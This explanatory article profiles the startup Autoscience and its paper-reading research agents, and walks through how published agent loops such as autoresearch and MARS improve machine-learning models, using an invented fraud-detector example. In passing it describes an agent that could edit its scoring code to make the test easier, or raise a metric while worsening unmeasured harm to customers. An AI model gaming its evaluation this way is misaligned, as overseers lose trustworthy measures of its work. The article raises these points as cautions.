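# Autoscience and its AI agents that read research papers and improve machine-learning models

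## What is Autoscience, and what did it announce in March 2026?

Autoscience is a startup in San Mateo, California, that builds AI systems to do machine-learning research, the search for better ways for computers to learn from data. On 18 March 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported that the company had developed a system of AI agents that read publicly available research papers, connect to a customer's machine-learning tools and run experiments to improve the customer's models. Autoscience announced $14 million in funding the same day. Its founder and chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told Semafor that a person has trouble getting through ten papers a week, while AI systems "can read 17,000 and figure out which ones were relevant" to a particular modelling problem.

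Semafor counted Autoscience among a wave of "autonomous labs", a label that covers rather different businesses. Another of its examples, a lab in Singapore that raised $45 million in December 2025, runs pharmaceutical and biotechnology experiments, which need chemicals and instruments. Autoscience's laboratory is virtual, and its experiments consist of training a program, measuring how well it does, changing something and training it again. The whole cycle can run inside a data centre, which removes one of the larger obstacles to automating it.

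### Models, data and agents

A model is a program that has learned from data to make predictions or produce text. A bank's fraud detector, for example, takes in facts about a card payment, such as the amount, the shop and the hour, and returns the estimated probability of fraud as a number between 0 and 1. It calculates that probability using a formula that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple model has a few dozen parameters, while a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions.

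Training sets the parameters. The bank gathers past payments that staff later labelled as fraudulent or honest. A training program runs them through the model, compares each output with the label and computes a penalty called the loss. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. For a fraudulent payment, the loss is about 0.11 if the model put the chance of fraud at 0.9, and about 2.30 if it put the chance at 0.1, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this until further shifts barely reduce it.

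People still have to choose which facts go into the model, what shape the formula has (its architecture), which loss to use, how large each shift should be and how to handle the rarity of fraud. Machine-learning researchers spend much of their time trying out such choices, and many of their papers propose new ones. Autoscience's agents work on these choices when they try to improve a model.

To find out whether a change has helped, a researcher has to evaluate the model on payments it wasn't trained on, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its training data and still do badly on anything new. If the bank has a million past payments, it might train on 800,000 and hold back two sets of 100,000. The researcher uses the first, called the validation set, to score every candidate model and the baseline, which is the existing model that a candidate has to beat, and keeps the candidate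 that scores best. The researcher uses the second, called the test set, only once, after the choice is final.

A separate test set is needed because the winning model's validation score tends to be too high. The score depends partly on which payments happened to land in the validation set, and the winner among hundreds of candidates probably won partly by luck. A researcher who keeps adjusting a model after each score also gradually fits it to the quirks of those 100,000 payments. The test set played no part in the choice, so it gives a fair estimate as long as nobody uses its score to choose again.

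This discipline matters more with automation, because agents can try many more candidates than people can. *AutoScientists* (2026), a paper about teams of research agents that is unrelated to the company, lists "overfitting to benchmark feedback" among the main risks of such systems. It also lists hidden test sets among the safeguards needed before using the agents outside the paper's benchmarks.

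In the sceptical opinion article *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) defines autonomous research tools as systems that perform tasks independently by designing their own workflows and using the tools available to them. Such an agent is usually a large language model run in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a paper search, a file editor and a way to run code. The model requests a tool, the software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. A chatbot typically waits for the next question after each answer, but an agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times, using the results of one experiment to help plan the next.

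An "AI scientist" is an agent, or a group of agents, that takes research from an idea to a written result. Such systems combine several language models, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Cowan told the magazine that his company's system differs from a chatbot because it is designed to generate ideas, test them and produce findings.

### From coursework to Carl and Mira

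Autoscience grew out of software that Cowan wrote as a student to save time on several final projects for machine-learning seminars. He had worked on machine learning at MIT and at X, the experimental-projects arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He told the trade magazine R&D World that the work on them felt "quite systematic and repetitive" (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*), so he tested how well an agent could think of an idea, read the related research, implement the idea and write the paper. The software sped up one of the projects considerably, and Cowan concluded that automated AI research was close. Built In SF's undated company profile, *Autoscience Institute*, gives 2024 as the founding year and a staff of six.

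Autoscience introduced its first system, Carl, in early March 2025. According to AI News (2025), Carl forms a hypothesis from existing literature, writes and runs code to test it, and then writes a paper with figures. The company promoted Carl as the first AI system to get papers through academic peer review, citing acceptances at workshops of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

People were still involved at several points. Autoscience's staff told Carl to "continue" or "stop" at certain stages to avoid wasting computing time, and they tidied citations and formatting. Other software could not call some newer OpenAI models, so staff copied the output across by hand. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of how AI scientists go wrong, therefore classifies Carl as semi-automated with human feedback, but classifies most steps of The AI Scientist, a rival from the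 Japanese company Sakana AI, as fully automated. Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that people were better at long-range planning, and he thought the sensible first step was to combine their strategy with a language model's ability to work through research literature. The goal was full autonomy, after which he hoped for "potentially hundreds of thousands" of automated researchers building on one another's work.

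By then, Autoscience was sometimes producing more papers than its own staff could read, Cowan said in the same interview. The second system, Mira, is an answer to that surplus. Carl comes up with hypotheses and writes papers, whereas Mira builds research ideas into the models that customers already have in live use. In *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026), Cowan reasons that once a system can do research on its own, good ideas stop being scarce and the burden becomes "implementing those research ideas in your model". Implementation is also the easiest part of the work to charge for, since a bank has an obvious reason to pay for a detector that catches more fraud, while few firms would pay for a workshop paper.

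### Automated scientists and automated engineers

In its press release of 18 March 2026, Autoscience described two kinds of AI system. "Automated scientists" come up with new algorithmic ideas and test them, and "automated engineers" optimise and deploy the ideas that pass.

The bank's fraud detector shows why the second job is necessary. An automated scientist might find that a new loss function for rare events beats the baseline on stored data. But the live detector has to return its answer while a customer waits at the till, and it has to accept data in whatever form the bank's other systems supply. A version that is slightly more accurate but ten times slower may be useless there. A person or an automated system has to make the new version fast enough, connect it to the rest of the bank's software and check that it is still more accurate in live use.

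Mira presumably includes both the scientists and the engineers, because Buntz describes it as automating the whole process from hypothesis to deployed improvement. The press release mentions neither Mira nor Carl, so it doesn't confirm this.

The company also sets many agents to work separately on the same problem and keeps the best result. Cowan told Buntz that having 100 systems work independently towards one goal had been "incredibly useful", and that customers' own teams would often like to run the same experiments, across a range of usual and unusual architectures, but don't have enough people. The best of 100 attempts will probably beat a single attempt, but choosing the best also inflates the winner's validation score, so the size of any gain is hard to judge without knowing which data were used to measure it.

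### The seed round and the service

General Catalyst, a large venture-capital firm, led the $14 million seed round, an early sale of shares to outside investors. The other investors were Toyota Ventures, the carmaker's venture arm; Perplexity Fund, which belongs to the AI search company Perplexity; and the venture firms MaC Ventures and S32. In its announcement, Autoscience did not give a valuation or say how much each investor had put in.

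Fourteen million dollars is a modest sum for a company that talks of compressing a decade of machine-learning research into months. Autoscience's *Senior / Staff Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement dated the day before the announcement, listed a salary of $300,000 to $500,000 a year plus shares. At those rates, the money would pay between 28 and 47 such salaries for one year, leaving nothing for the large amount of computing needed to run hundreds of agents that train models.

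Autoscience plans to use the money to hire more engineers and expand its managed service for what it called a select group of Fortune 500 and large private companies that train specialised models where mistakes are expensive. It runs the system for these customers instead of selling them software to operate. Hundreds of automated scientists are supposed to improve a customer's models continuously. The first deployments are aimed at high-stakes financial applications, manufacturing and fraud detection. Cowan told Buntz that improving the system's own training process, a form of recursive self-improvement, was also on the roadmap.

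Autoscience's sales argument is that companies are slow to use new research. Cowan told Buntz that some take months, or more than a year, to work the latest research into their models, and he put the cost at "six- or seven-figure differences to their bottom line" over that year. Toyota Ventures says on its website that the product delivers production-ready improvements "in days, not months". Both have a stake in the company's success, and neither gives a worked example. The delay is plausible, but reading and coding account for only part of it. At a bank or a manufacturer, a new model may also have to pass security reviews, run in trials alongside the old model and be approved by whoever answers for its mistakes, and faster research would not shorten those steps.

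Autoscience seems to have paying customers. In a job advertisement dated 7 July 2026, *Project Manager* (2026), the company mentioned "paying enterprise customers now on the platform" and sought someone to turn commitments to customers into priorities and timelines for its engineers and researchers. It did not say how many customers it had, who they were or what they paid.

### What the company has not published

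Autoscience does not appear to have released a technical description of Mira, and little technical information about Carl is public either. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a paper on how well agents reproduce known improvements to a language model, cites a "Carl technical report", but the reference leads to the company blog post that introduced Carl as the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

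Autoscience's job advertisements give some hints about its technology. An undated one, *Machine Learning Research Scientist*, seeks someone to adapt reasoning models using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. The company says that experience building multi-agent systems on top of other firms' language models does not count as the expertise it wants. Carl still relied partly on OpenAI's models in March 2025, but Autoscience has evidently been trying to develop its own for at least some steps of the research. Its engineering advertisement adds that the research agents run on systems that must stay up around the clock, and asks for experience with Google's cloud or a similar one. None of this shows how Mira chooses among papers, how many experiments it runs for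 each improvement it delivers, or whether it withholds a test set from its agents.

The March announcement also lacks measured results from customers. Such results could be useful without revealing a customer's name or data. For a fraud detector, they would include the error rates of the baseline and the new model on a test set that the agents had never used, the same comparison after some months in production, the cost of computing, and the hours that people put in. The announcement's evidence of ability consists of the workshop paper and a silver medal in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Autoscience earned both before it announced the round.

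## How does an agent get from a research paper to a better model?

Autoscience hasn't published how Mira works, but other developers have released the code of agents that do a similar job. These agents change the program that trains a model, run it, and keep the change if the score improves. Two designs from early 2026 differ widely in the details. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, edits a single training program and pursues one series of changes. MARS, by a team at Google Cloud AI Research, keeps several approaches open and applies lessons from one to another.

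Starting from a paper that a person or another program has already chosen, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
method = extract(paper)
best = baseline
best_score = score(baseline, validation_set)
notes = []

while time and money remain:
    hypothesis = propose(method, best, notes)
    candidate = edit(best, hypothesis)
    trial = run_small(candidate)

    while trial crashed and fixes remain:
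        candidate = fix(candidate, trial.error)
        trial = run_small(candidate)

    if trial looks promising:
        train_fully(candidate)
        new_score = score(candidate, validation_set)
        if new_score > best_score:
            best, best_score = candidate, new_score

    notes.append(hypothesis, result)

return best
```

A language model does the work in `extract`, `propose`, `edit` and `fix`. Ordinary software can do most of the rest, including comparing the new score with the old one.

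### One paper and one fraud detector

In the bank fraud example, with invented figures, the validation set contains 100,000 past payments, of which 2,000 were frauds. The bank's staff have time to check 4,000 alerts from a set this size, so the detector scores every payment and flags the 4,000 highest. The baseline catches 1,200 of the frauds, or 60%, and its other 2,800 alerts are false alarms. The number of alerts has to stay fixed, because any detector can catch more fraud by flagging more payments.

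An agent receives a paper on focal loss, a method Facebook researchers published in 2017 for training models to find objects in photographs. Picking this paper out of thousands is a separate problem. The steps below are based on agents whose designs have been published, and Mira may do any of them differently.

The agent first extracts the method, which here is one formula and one setting. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss, −ln(p), by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer and γ (gamma) is a number the researcher chooses. With γ at 2, the loss on a payment falls from 0.105 to 0.001 if p was 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.87 if p was 0.1.

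The difference matters because there are so many honest payments. If p is 0.9 for each of the 784,000 honest payments in the training data and 0.1 for each of the 16,000 frauds, the honest payments make up 69% of the total penalty under the usual loss and less than 3% under focal loss. With the usual loss, much of the training therefore goes into slightly raising p for payments the detector already gets right.

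From this, the agent forms a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. It predicts that if focal loss replaces the current loss and nothing else changes, the detector will catch more than 1,200 of the 2,000 frauds with 4,000 alerts. With a vaguer hypothesis, such as that focal loss suits rare events, the agent could count almost any result as a success.

The agent then finds the lines in the bank's training program that compute the loss and rewrites them. Before starting the hour-long full training run, it tries the new program on a tenth of the training data, and the program crashes within seconds. The detector had given one fraud a probability of exactly 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The agent had left out the old code's safeguard against this. It reads the error message, sets a lower limit for p and runs the trial again.

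This time the program finishes, but the candidate catches only 1,060 frauds, while the baseline catches 1,090 after training on the same tenth of the data. The agent searches the code for a reason and finds that the bank already counts every fraud 20 times to make up for how rare frauds are, so adding focal loss overcorrects. When the agent removes the extra counting, the candidate catches 1,115 frauds. An agent can't learn about such a clash from a paper, because the researchers tested the method in their own program, not the bank's.

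The agent now trains the candidate on all the data, and the candidate catches 1,225 frauds in the validation set, up from 1,200. The agent keeps this version and measures later changes against it. Next it tries setting γ to 1, which catches 1,240, and keeps that version. It then tries 0.5, which catches 1,231, and discards it. When time runs out, it returns the version that scored 1,240. The detector now catches 62% of the frauds, and because the number of alerts hasn't changed, it also raises 40 fewer false alarms. The 40 extra catches could be due to chance, and a validation score can't rule that out.

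### Autoresearch: one program and one path

Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first employees and later the head of AI at Tesla, had been running much the same loop by hand. In *nanochat*, a project for training small language models cheaply, he describes how he likes to change something in the code, retrain a small model and see if the change helped (Karpathy, 2025). In March 2026, he released a program that has an agent do this.

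Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files:

- `prepare.py` downloads the data and computes the score. The agent may not change it.
- `train.py` holds the whole training program for a small language model. The agent may change anything in it, from the shape of the model to the size of each training step.
- `program.md` contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

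Locking the scoring code is a sensible precaution, since an agent that could edit it might raise its score by making the test easier.

The score is the model's error on held-back text, measured in bits per byte, and lower is better. A model that scores 1 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size, because a byte has eight bits. Counting per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different lengths. If error were counted per piece, a model with shorter pieces would look better just because each piece is easier to predict.

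Every experiment trains for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 an hour, or 100 overnight. If the error falls, the agent saves the new code and continues from there; otherwise, it goes back to the last saved version. In his announcement, which Garry's List quotes, Karpathy describes the improvements accumulating as successive saved versions of a single training program.

According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, which is tolerable when each takes five minutes on one chip. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a larger model, and it trained 11% faster.

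The result on the larger model is better evidence than the falling error on the small one, because the measure changed as well as the model. Nanochat's leaderboard ranks training programs by how long they take to produce a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of tests. The record was 2.02 hours on 4 March, so an 11% cut brings it to about 1.8 hours. Changes that suited only one small model and one validation set would probably not have shortened the larger model's training.

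Kahn also reports a trial closer to what Autoscience sells. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model and data from his company. He reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Kahn doesn't say what Lütke measured or on which data, so the trial mainly shows that the loop can run on a company's own model with little preparation.

### What short trials miss

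The five-minute limit makes experiments on the same computer comparable, but it favours models that learn quickly over those that would end up better. Karpathy acknowledges that the limit also means results from different computers aren't comparable.

The team at SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on rented computers, ran into this problem when it gave an autoresearch agent 16 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. Thirteen were Nvidia H100s and three were somewhat faster H200s. The agent found that identical settings scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on the H200s, which fitted 9% more training steps into five minutes. That difference was larger than the total gain from all the experiments after about the first 420. A candidate tested on an H200 against a baseline from an H100 could easily have looked like an improvement because of the chip alone.

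The agent then began to screen ideas on the slower chips and repeat the best two or three on the faster ones. Some rankings changed between the two. One setting, which governs how far the training steps shrink towards the end of a run, sometimes won on the slower chips but consistently lost on the faster ones. The fraud example has a similar problem, because a method that helps when the detector trains on 80,000 payments may do nothing when it trains on 800,000. A full run shows whether a method that did well in a trial still helps, but the agent won't find out that an idea was good if it dropped the idea after a poor trial.

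### Is this research or tuning?

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that also run many experiments automatically to choose and adjust a model. AutoML systems typically pick their next change at random or by an evolutionary procedure, which makes small changes to the best versions so far. Karpathy replied that one such method was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

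A commenter in a Hacker News discussion in March 2026 put the objection more precisely. The commenter said that an agent could in theory invent a new technique, but that most of what autoresearch had changed were numbers, such as the size of the training steps, and that Bayesian optimisation would have found them much faster. That method, which needs no language model, fits a statistical curve to the results so far and uses it to choose which numbers to try next.

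SkyPilot's run supports the commenter's point. The winning configuration is a list of settings. Of the 0.029 total drop in error, 0.022 came in the first 200 experiments, when the agent was adjusting obvious settings. SkyPilot describes the later discovery that a wider model worked better as the biggest single jump, but that whole phase reduced the error by only 0.004.

Karpathy granted that the agent tends towards tuning when its instructions are vague, and said he had briefly considered the name "autotune". But he gave a counterexample in a reply on Hacker News (2026). For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, another project for training small language models quickly. The agent produced more tuning and also new components for the model, two of which helped. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65, although he didn't separate the effects of the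 components and the tuning.

In the fraud example, the agent needed the paper to replace the loss function, but an ordinary tuning program could have found that γ works better at 1 than at 2. If most of a customer's gains come from tuning, the customer could get them more cheaply without paying a company to read papers. Karpathy's second round suggests that outside ideas give an agent something to try besides changing numbers. He said he was building a version with a queue of ideas from papers and other people's code.

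All these agents also depend on a score that a computer can calculate. Karpathy says any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate will do. But The Decoder reports that he doesn't expect AI models' gains in coding and other easily checked work to carry over smoothly to less measurable tasks. In fraud detection, for example, it's easy to count the frauds a model catches in past data, but harder to score the annoyance of honest customers whose cards stop working. If the score leaves out that annoyance, an agent can raise the score while making the annoyance worse.

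### How MARS chooses which attempt to extend

Autoresearch keeps a change only if the score improves at once, so it can lose a good idea that starts badly. For example, a different kind of fraud detector, one that also checks whether several cards have paid from the same phone, might catch 1,186 frauds at first but 1,260 after a few rounds of adjustment. An agent on a single path would discard it at 1,186, before making those adjustments.

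Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *MARS* by keeping all attempts in a search tree. They built the system for past Kaggle contests and gave it 24 hours for each. MARS first works out from the contest's description which score counts and whether higher is better. If the organisers haven't supplied a validation set, it sets aside 20% of the training data for one. It then studies the rest of the data and searches the web for several quite different kinds of model. It tries the lightest of these first.

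Each attempt is a complete code repository, with files that prepare the data, train a model and produce predictions. One agent writes a plan in plain English, another divides the plan into modules, and a third writes and tests the modules one by one before joining them with a main script. Later changes replace only the affected blocks of code. On 22 of the easier contests, the best solutions averaged about 1,100 lines in nearly seven files. When the team switched off the division into modules, the best solutions averaged 475 lines in a single file and did worse.

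From there, MARS can draft a solution from scratch, which starts a new branch of the tree, or improve an existing solution, which extends a branch. If the code crashes, MARS tries up to 10 repairs and abandons that version if those fail. It tries to improve each working solution at most twice, but it can improve the resulting versions in turn. It starts a new branch when its best score hasn't risen for a set number of attempts, or when it reaches a dead end.

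To choose which branch to extend, MARS calculates a value for each:

value = Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward from the attempts in that branch, n is the number of those attempts, and N is the number of attempts in the whole tree. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has hardly explored. Because n is in the denominator, the second term is large for a branch with few attempts and shrinks as they accumulate. MARS picks the branch with the highest value, then applies the same rule to the solutions within it until it reaches one it may still improve.

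MARS calculates the reward by rescaling the scores so that the worst attempt so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the fraud detectors in the tree have scored between 1,150 and 1,240, a score of 1,186 becomes 36/90, or 0.4. The table shows a tree with ten attempts and c set at 0.5. The figures are again invented and leave out an adjustment for running time.

| Branch | Attempts (n) | Average reward (Q) | Exploration term | Value |
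|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector with a new loss | 6 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Decision trees | 3 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Cards linked by phone | 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

MARS would extend the linked-card detector next, even though it has the lowest average, because one attempt is too little to judge it by. If the improved version gets a reward of only 0.3, the branch's average drops to 0.35 and its exploration term to 0.55, for a value of 0.90, and the search returns to the existing detector, whose value is now 1.02. If the improved version instead catches 1,231 frauds, its reward is 0.9, the branch's value becomes 1.20, and MARS stays with it. The formula gives an idea a second chance after a weak start, but further chances depend on results, so a promising idea can still be dropped.

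### The price of a slow experiment

A slow experiment takes time that could have gone to several quick ones, so MARS multiplies the rescaled score by (t/L)^(−0.07), where t is the running time and L is the time limit. With a four-hour limit, the multiplier is 1 for a four-hour run and about 1.10 for a one-hour run, so the slower solution needs a rescaled score about 10% higher to be equally attractive for further work.

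Chen and colleagues tested other strengths for this adjustment. Results got worse with an exponent of 0, which ignores time, and with −0.15, which made the search drift towards trivial models that ran quickly. With the standard setting, 19.5% of attempts beat the best validation score so far, compared with 16.1% when the search ignored time. Both rates are far above the 3% in Karpathy's run, but MARS builds its solutions from scratch, whereas Karpathy's agent started from a program he had already tuned by hand. A bank's established fraud detector would be more like Karpathy's case.

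Running time affects only which branch MARS extends. At the end, MARS returns the solution with the best validation score, however long that solution took to run. The formula also uses the time for the whole experiment, including training, which is a poor guide to whether the finished detector would be fast enough for live use. A bank would have to include detection speed in the score or reject slow candidates.

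### Carrying lessons between attempts

A long search produces more text than a language model can take in at once, so the agent needs a short record of what it has learned. After each working attempt, MARS has one agent summarise the results and another compare the new code with the best solution so far. The second agent writes a "lesson", which states the change that seems to have mattered, its effect on the score and a general rule for later attempts. MARS keeps separate lessons about errors and how it fixed them, and uses the 30 most recent lessons of the relevant kind.

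In a contest on detecting cancer in tissue images, MARS averaged the predictions of several models and scored 0.976, although one of them scored 0.982 alone. In the logs, this model had learned much faster than another in the group, so averaging mixed good predictions with poor ones. MARS recorded a rule against simply averaging models of very different quality. In the fraud example, a useful lesson would be to remove the extra counting of frauds before adding focal loss, which could prevent the same mistake in another branch.

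MARS often transfers lessons in this way. About 66% of its solutions used at least one earlier lesson, and 63% of the lessons it used to improve solutions came from a different branch. Autoresearch's agent can also learn from earlier experiments, but it has no equivalent procedure for comparing attempts and storing the conclusions.

A wrong lesson spreads just as easily as a correct one. Chen and colleagues had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, check all 3,611 lessons about solutions. It judged that 88% had linked the score to the right change and about 420 had not. The team read 20 lessons itself and found 18 correct. Both checks rely on reading code and logs, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong. To test a lesson properly, the agent would have to undo the change and run both versions several times, which is slow when each run takes hours. There is better evidence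 that the lessons help on balance, even though some are mistaken, because performance on the contests dropped sharply with the memory switched off.

### What Autoscience has confirmed

Autoscience's public statements cover the beginning and end of the process better than the middle. The right-hand column below is inferred from published systems and doesn't describe Mira itself.

| Step | What Autoscience or its chief executive has said | What published systems suggest |
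|---|---|---|
| Take a method from a paper | Agents read public papers and select relevant ones (Semafor) | A language model turns the paper into a plan and settings; neither autoresearch nor MARS starts from a paper by default |
| State and test a hypothesis | "Automated scientists" do this (Autoscience) | The agent proposes one change and names the score that it should improve |
| Write code and fix errors | Agents connect to customers' tools and run experiments (Semafor) | The agent reads error messages and makes a limited number of repairs |
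| Run a small trial first | Nothing specific | Short runs or smaller models, then a full run for the best |
| Keep or discard | Takes the best results from about 100 systems (R&D World) | Comparison with the best validation score so far |
| Share lessons | The systems work independently (R&D World) | Each agent may keep notes on its own attempts |
| Put the result into live use | "Automated engineers" optimise and deploy it (Autoscience) | Outside the scope of autoresearch and MARS |

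Extraction from papers is central to Autoscience's pitch, but it is the step where the two published designs offer the least help. Karpathy had to point his agent to another project before it tried new components. MARS searches the web for suitable kinds of model, but Chen and colleagues say their tests don't cover work such as synthesising research literature.

### A hundred agents on one goal

Cowan finds it very useful to run 100 independent agents and keep the best result, because at least one success can be likely even when each agent's chance is small. Suppose each agent has a 3% chance of finding a version of the fraud detector that catches at least 1,240 frauds. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%, so the company would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one such version.

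Real agents are unlikely to be that independent. If they all use the same language model and read the same papers, they will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If all 100 did exactly the same thing, the chance would still be 3%. Autoscience could increase the variety by giving each agent different papers, instructions or starting models. Cowan's remark that the systems explore a range of architectures, including unconventional ones, suggests that it does something like this.

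Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers, a team of Claude agents that work on AI safety problems, have isolated workspaces but share findings and code. Sharing lets the agents build on each other's successes and avoid repeating failed experiments, but it can also draw all of them towards an early idea that later turns out to be mediocre. Karpathy also wants agents to collaborate, and describes the goal as imitating a whole research community. Autoscience's agents run independently, so they avoid crowding around one idea but probably repeat a good deal of work.

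SkyPilot ran experiments in parallel another way, with one agent using 16 GPUs and planning batches of 10 to 13 experiments. The agent tested six widths for the language model in a single batch and saw the trend at once. An agent working one experiment at a time might have tried one new width, seen no gain and moved on. SkyPilot estimates that the parallel run reached its best score in 8 hours, compared with 72 for a single GPU. But running 16 GPUs for 8 hours uses 128 GPU-hours, nearly 80% more than the single GPU's 72. Commenters on Hacker News made a similar calculation and pointed out that an agent with one GPU could also have tried all six widths before choosing.

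The extra computing may well be worth it for a company losing money to fraud every day. MARS cost an average of $60.50 per contest in language-model fees for a 24-hour run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At SkyPilot's price of about $2 an hour for a GPU, 100 such runs would cost roughly $11,000, including those fees. That is much less than the six- or seven-figure losses Cowan attributes to slow adoption of research, but the runs would cost far more for models that take days and many GPUs to train.

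## Does reading thousands of papers help?

In the fraud example, somebody had already given the agent the paper on focal loss. Cowan's claim to Semafor concerns the step before that, in which an AI system reads 17,000 papers and works out which of them matter for one modelling problem. A person who reads ten papers a week would need almost 33 years to read that many. Reading faster gives the customer a better model only if the system picks useful papers and their methods work on the customer's data.

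### How many papers there are

Autoscience said in its press release that researchers post more than 2,000 machine-learning papers a week on arXiv, a free online archive for papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed yet. Buntz repeats the figure, but arXiv's own counts for machine learning are much lower. *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), the archive's list for its machine-learning category, has 3,460 entries, or about 780 a week. *Showing new listings for Friday, 12 June 2026* (2026) has 121 new papers in the category, and five such days would make about 600.

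The company's figure of 2,000 papers a week is about two and a half times the number in the machine-learning category, but it's plausible for everything that touches machine learning, because such papers also appear under AI, language, statistics and other headings. Buntz puts the AI category alone at 3,500 to 4,000 papers a month, though many of those also count as machine learning. All of computer science came to 136,823 papers in 2025, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*, or about 2,600 a week.

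If 780 new papers come out each week, 17,000 papers would be about five months of work. At 2,000 a week, they would be about two months. A system that read only the newest 17,000 would miss the focal loss paper, which dates from 2017.

### Narrowing 17,000 papers to a few

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a paper has roughly 10,000 tokens, 17,000 papers have 170 million. In early 2026, the context window of leading models, the amount of text they can take in at once, was typically about a million tokens, or 100 papers. Buntz writes that Autoscience designed its systems to maintain "full context across the entire body of published research". The computer-science papers of 2025 alone would come to about 1.4 billion tokens, so the phrase presumably refers to a collection that the systems can search.

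A model could still read the papers one at a time. That would cost only $340 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, so the part of Cowan's claim about reading is true. Comparing the papers is harder. Even 200-token summaries of each paper would total 3.4 million tokens, and the system would have to go through them again for each new customer because relevance depends on the problem. It makes more sense to discard most of the papers with quick methods first and read only a shortlist carefully.

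One quick method uses text embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The system can do this once for every abstract and store the results. When a customer brings a problem, the system embeds a description of it and looks for the closest stored vectors, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

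The formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds the products, and divides by the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a simple meaning. The invented vectors below have only three, which stand for payments, rarity and images.

| Paper | Search for "detect card fraud" (0.9, 0.4, 0) | Search for "learn from very rare cases" (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |
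|---|---|---|
| Survey of payment fraud (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Focal loss for objects in photographs (0, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The obvious search ranks the survey far above focal loss, because focal loss comes from work on photographs. To find focal loss, the agent has to describe the difficulty (very few examples of one kind) instead of the business. Many useful methods come from other fields, so the agent's choice of searches matters as much as the number of papers it can search.

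Keyword search finds exact names, such as "focal loss", that embedding search may not distinguish from similar terms, but it misses papers that use different words for the same thing. Citation search starts from one good paper and follows its references to earlier work and its citations to later work. It works well for finding improved versions and criticisms of a method, but it helps little with a week-old paper that nobody has cited.

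The system then merges the results and has a language model rank them. The model sees a description of the customer's problem with each abstract and judges how well they fit. It reads only the best candidates in full. With invented but reasonable numbers, the process might look like this:

| Stage | Papers | Tokens per paper | Tokens the language model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, keyword and citation search | 17,000 | 0 | 0 |
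| Ranking from abstracts | 300 | 250 | 75,000 |
| Full reading | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The language model now reads 275,000 tokens, about one six-hundredth of the original 170 million, but the selection stages also discard useful papers. If the first stage keeps 80% of the useful papers and the second keeps 70% of those, only 56% are read in full, and the agent has no way to detect that it missed the rest.

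Research agents also use search to check ideas they already have. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes Sakana's AI Scientist, which generates ideas and then filters them using web access and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. This can stop an agent from repeating published work, but the ideas come mainly from the language model.

None of these filters measures whether a method works. One new paper in the 12 June list describes a way to detect anomalies, names fraud as a use and reports better average precision than 14 leading methods on a public benchmark. A ranking model would reasonably put it near the top for a bank, although the benchmark didn't compare the method with the bank's own detector. Anomaly detectors also usually look for unusual cases without using labels, whereas the bank has 16,000 labelled frauds to train on.

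### What papers did for Google's system

Some of the best evidence that papers can help an agent comes from ERA, a Google system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). Like MARS, ERA uses a language model and a search tree to raise a program's score.

The team's most informative test used data on gene activity in single cells. Results from different laboratories differ for technical reasons, and biologists need software that removes those differences without erasing real biological ones. Nearly 300 tools attempt this, and a public leaderboard scores some of them with 13 measures on six datasets. ERA improved its programs on a separate dataset, and the team then scored them on the leaderboard's 1.7 million cells.

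The team first ran ERA without any advice. It produced a program that resembled ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard, but scored higher. The language model had presumably learned about ComBat in training, so even an agent given no papers still knows a good deal of the older literature.

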